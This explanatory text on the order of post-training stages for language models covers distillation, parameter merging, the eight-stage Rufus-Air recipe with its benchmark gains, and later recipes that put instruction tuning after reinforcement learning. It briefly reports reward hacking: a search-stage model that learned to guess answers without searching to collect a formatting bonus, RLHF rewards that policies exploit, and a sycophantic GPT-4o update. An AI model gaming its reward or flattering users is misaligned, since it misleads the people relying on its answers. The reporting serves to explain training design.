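Distillation shows a weaker benefit on tests of open-ended quality. In MiMo-V2-Flash, it raised the score on difficult chat prompts from 50.0 to 54.1 but lowered the creative writing score from 90.1 to 86.2. On both tests, the best available teacher was the student's own earlier version, so there was no stronger specialist to learn from.

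Developers can also combine specialists by merging their parameters, without further training. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, merged pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models trained on different tasks. With one common merging method, instruction-tuned specialists lost 19% of their performance on average, and those trained with GRPO lost 7%. Reinforcement learning had changed the parameters much less, by 0.78 on mathematics compared with 6.5 for instruction tuning. This fits the evidence that a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers.

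### Rufus-Air, stage by stage

*Rufus-Air*, from a team at Amazon, follows the older approach of training one model through a single long sequence of stages. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, and measured each stage's effect on the skill it was meant to improve.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction tuning | None (imitation) | – | – | – |
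| 2. Reasoning | Programs | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| 3. Coding | Software tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| 4. Instruction following | Programs and a model as judge | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| 5. General agent | Rules | Retail customer service | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| 6. Coding agent | Software tests | Fixing real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| 7. Search agent | A model as judge | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
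| 8. RLHF | A learned reward model | Hard chat prompts (Arena-Hard v2) | 83.1 | 89.1 |

The first stage, instruction tuning, used nine million examples from 17 public datasets and took about 13 days on 512 GPUs, the most compute of any stage the team could account for. The team insists that this stage is more than a warm-up. After instruction tuning alone, the model beat the official GLM-4.5-Air, which had been through reinforcement learning, by 24 points on IFBench and 7 points on a mathematics competition, but scored 6 points lower on GPQA.

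In the stages with checkable rewards, most of the effort went into choosing prompts. Each answer's score is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer scores 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The reasoning stage therefore left out problems that the model solved more than 80% of the time and those it never solved.

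The team included RLHF because final answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming more useful, and because nothing in those stages checked the answers for harmful or incoherent content. It placed RLHF last because the RLHF reward is the easiest to exploit, and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it. Checkable rewards can also be exploited. An early version of the search stage gave the model a small bonus for putting its final answer in the required box, and the model learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching.

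An open reward model with eight billion parameters scored the answers in the RLHF stage, and suitable prompts were hard to find. The model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether an answer met a complex set of constraints, so the team ruled out instruction-following and agent prompts. The scores were also inconsistent on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of broad and complicated requests. Training on those prompts raised the reward slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team settled on 75,815 simpler prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and subtracted a penalty from the reward when answers were too long.

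The final stage raised the score on hard chat prompts from 83.06 to 89.05 and on creative writing from 38.56 to 52.97. The other tests the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points, so the stage seems to have done little harm to other abilities. The chat and writing scores are win rates against an old version of GPT-4, judged by Claude Sonnet 4, so they estimate human preference only indirectly. The official GLM-4.5-Air still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3. None of the benchmarks in the main comparison tests harmlessness, although that was one of the stage's aims.

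The Amazon team doesn't claim that its order is the best one. Earlier experiments and the compute budget influenced the choice, and the team did not try training specialists and distilling them instead.

### Instruction tuning after reinforcement learning

Two recipes from November 2026 depart further from the classic order. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of six open models. Three of them, including the largest, with 375 billion parameters, went through reinforcement learning before instruction tuning. Two others had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no instruction tuning.

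*Limite 1B* (2026) begins with imitation of a stronger model, followed by a short DPO run, two rounds of reinforcement learning, two brief instruction-tuning stages on longer examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Its developers think of instruction tuning as the way to introduce a specific ability and reinforcement learning as the way to sharpen it. On that account, instruction tuning need not happen only once or only at the start, since a developer may want to add an ability at any point.

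### What closed laboratories disclose

All of these recipes come from developers who release their models' weights. Lambert writes that developers have not released full training details for the most complex models of this period, and that leading ones such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training.

The closed laboratories have published only parts of their post-training sequences. Google DeepMind's study of Gemini shows that instruction tuning comes before other post-training in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that the company was combining several reward signals in 2025. Anthropic described the two phases of Constitutional AI in 2022, but that is poor evidence of how it trains Claude now. These disclosures don't establish how often instruction tuning recurs in the training of current models, or how much of that training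 still depends on human comparisons.
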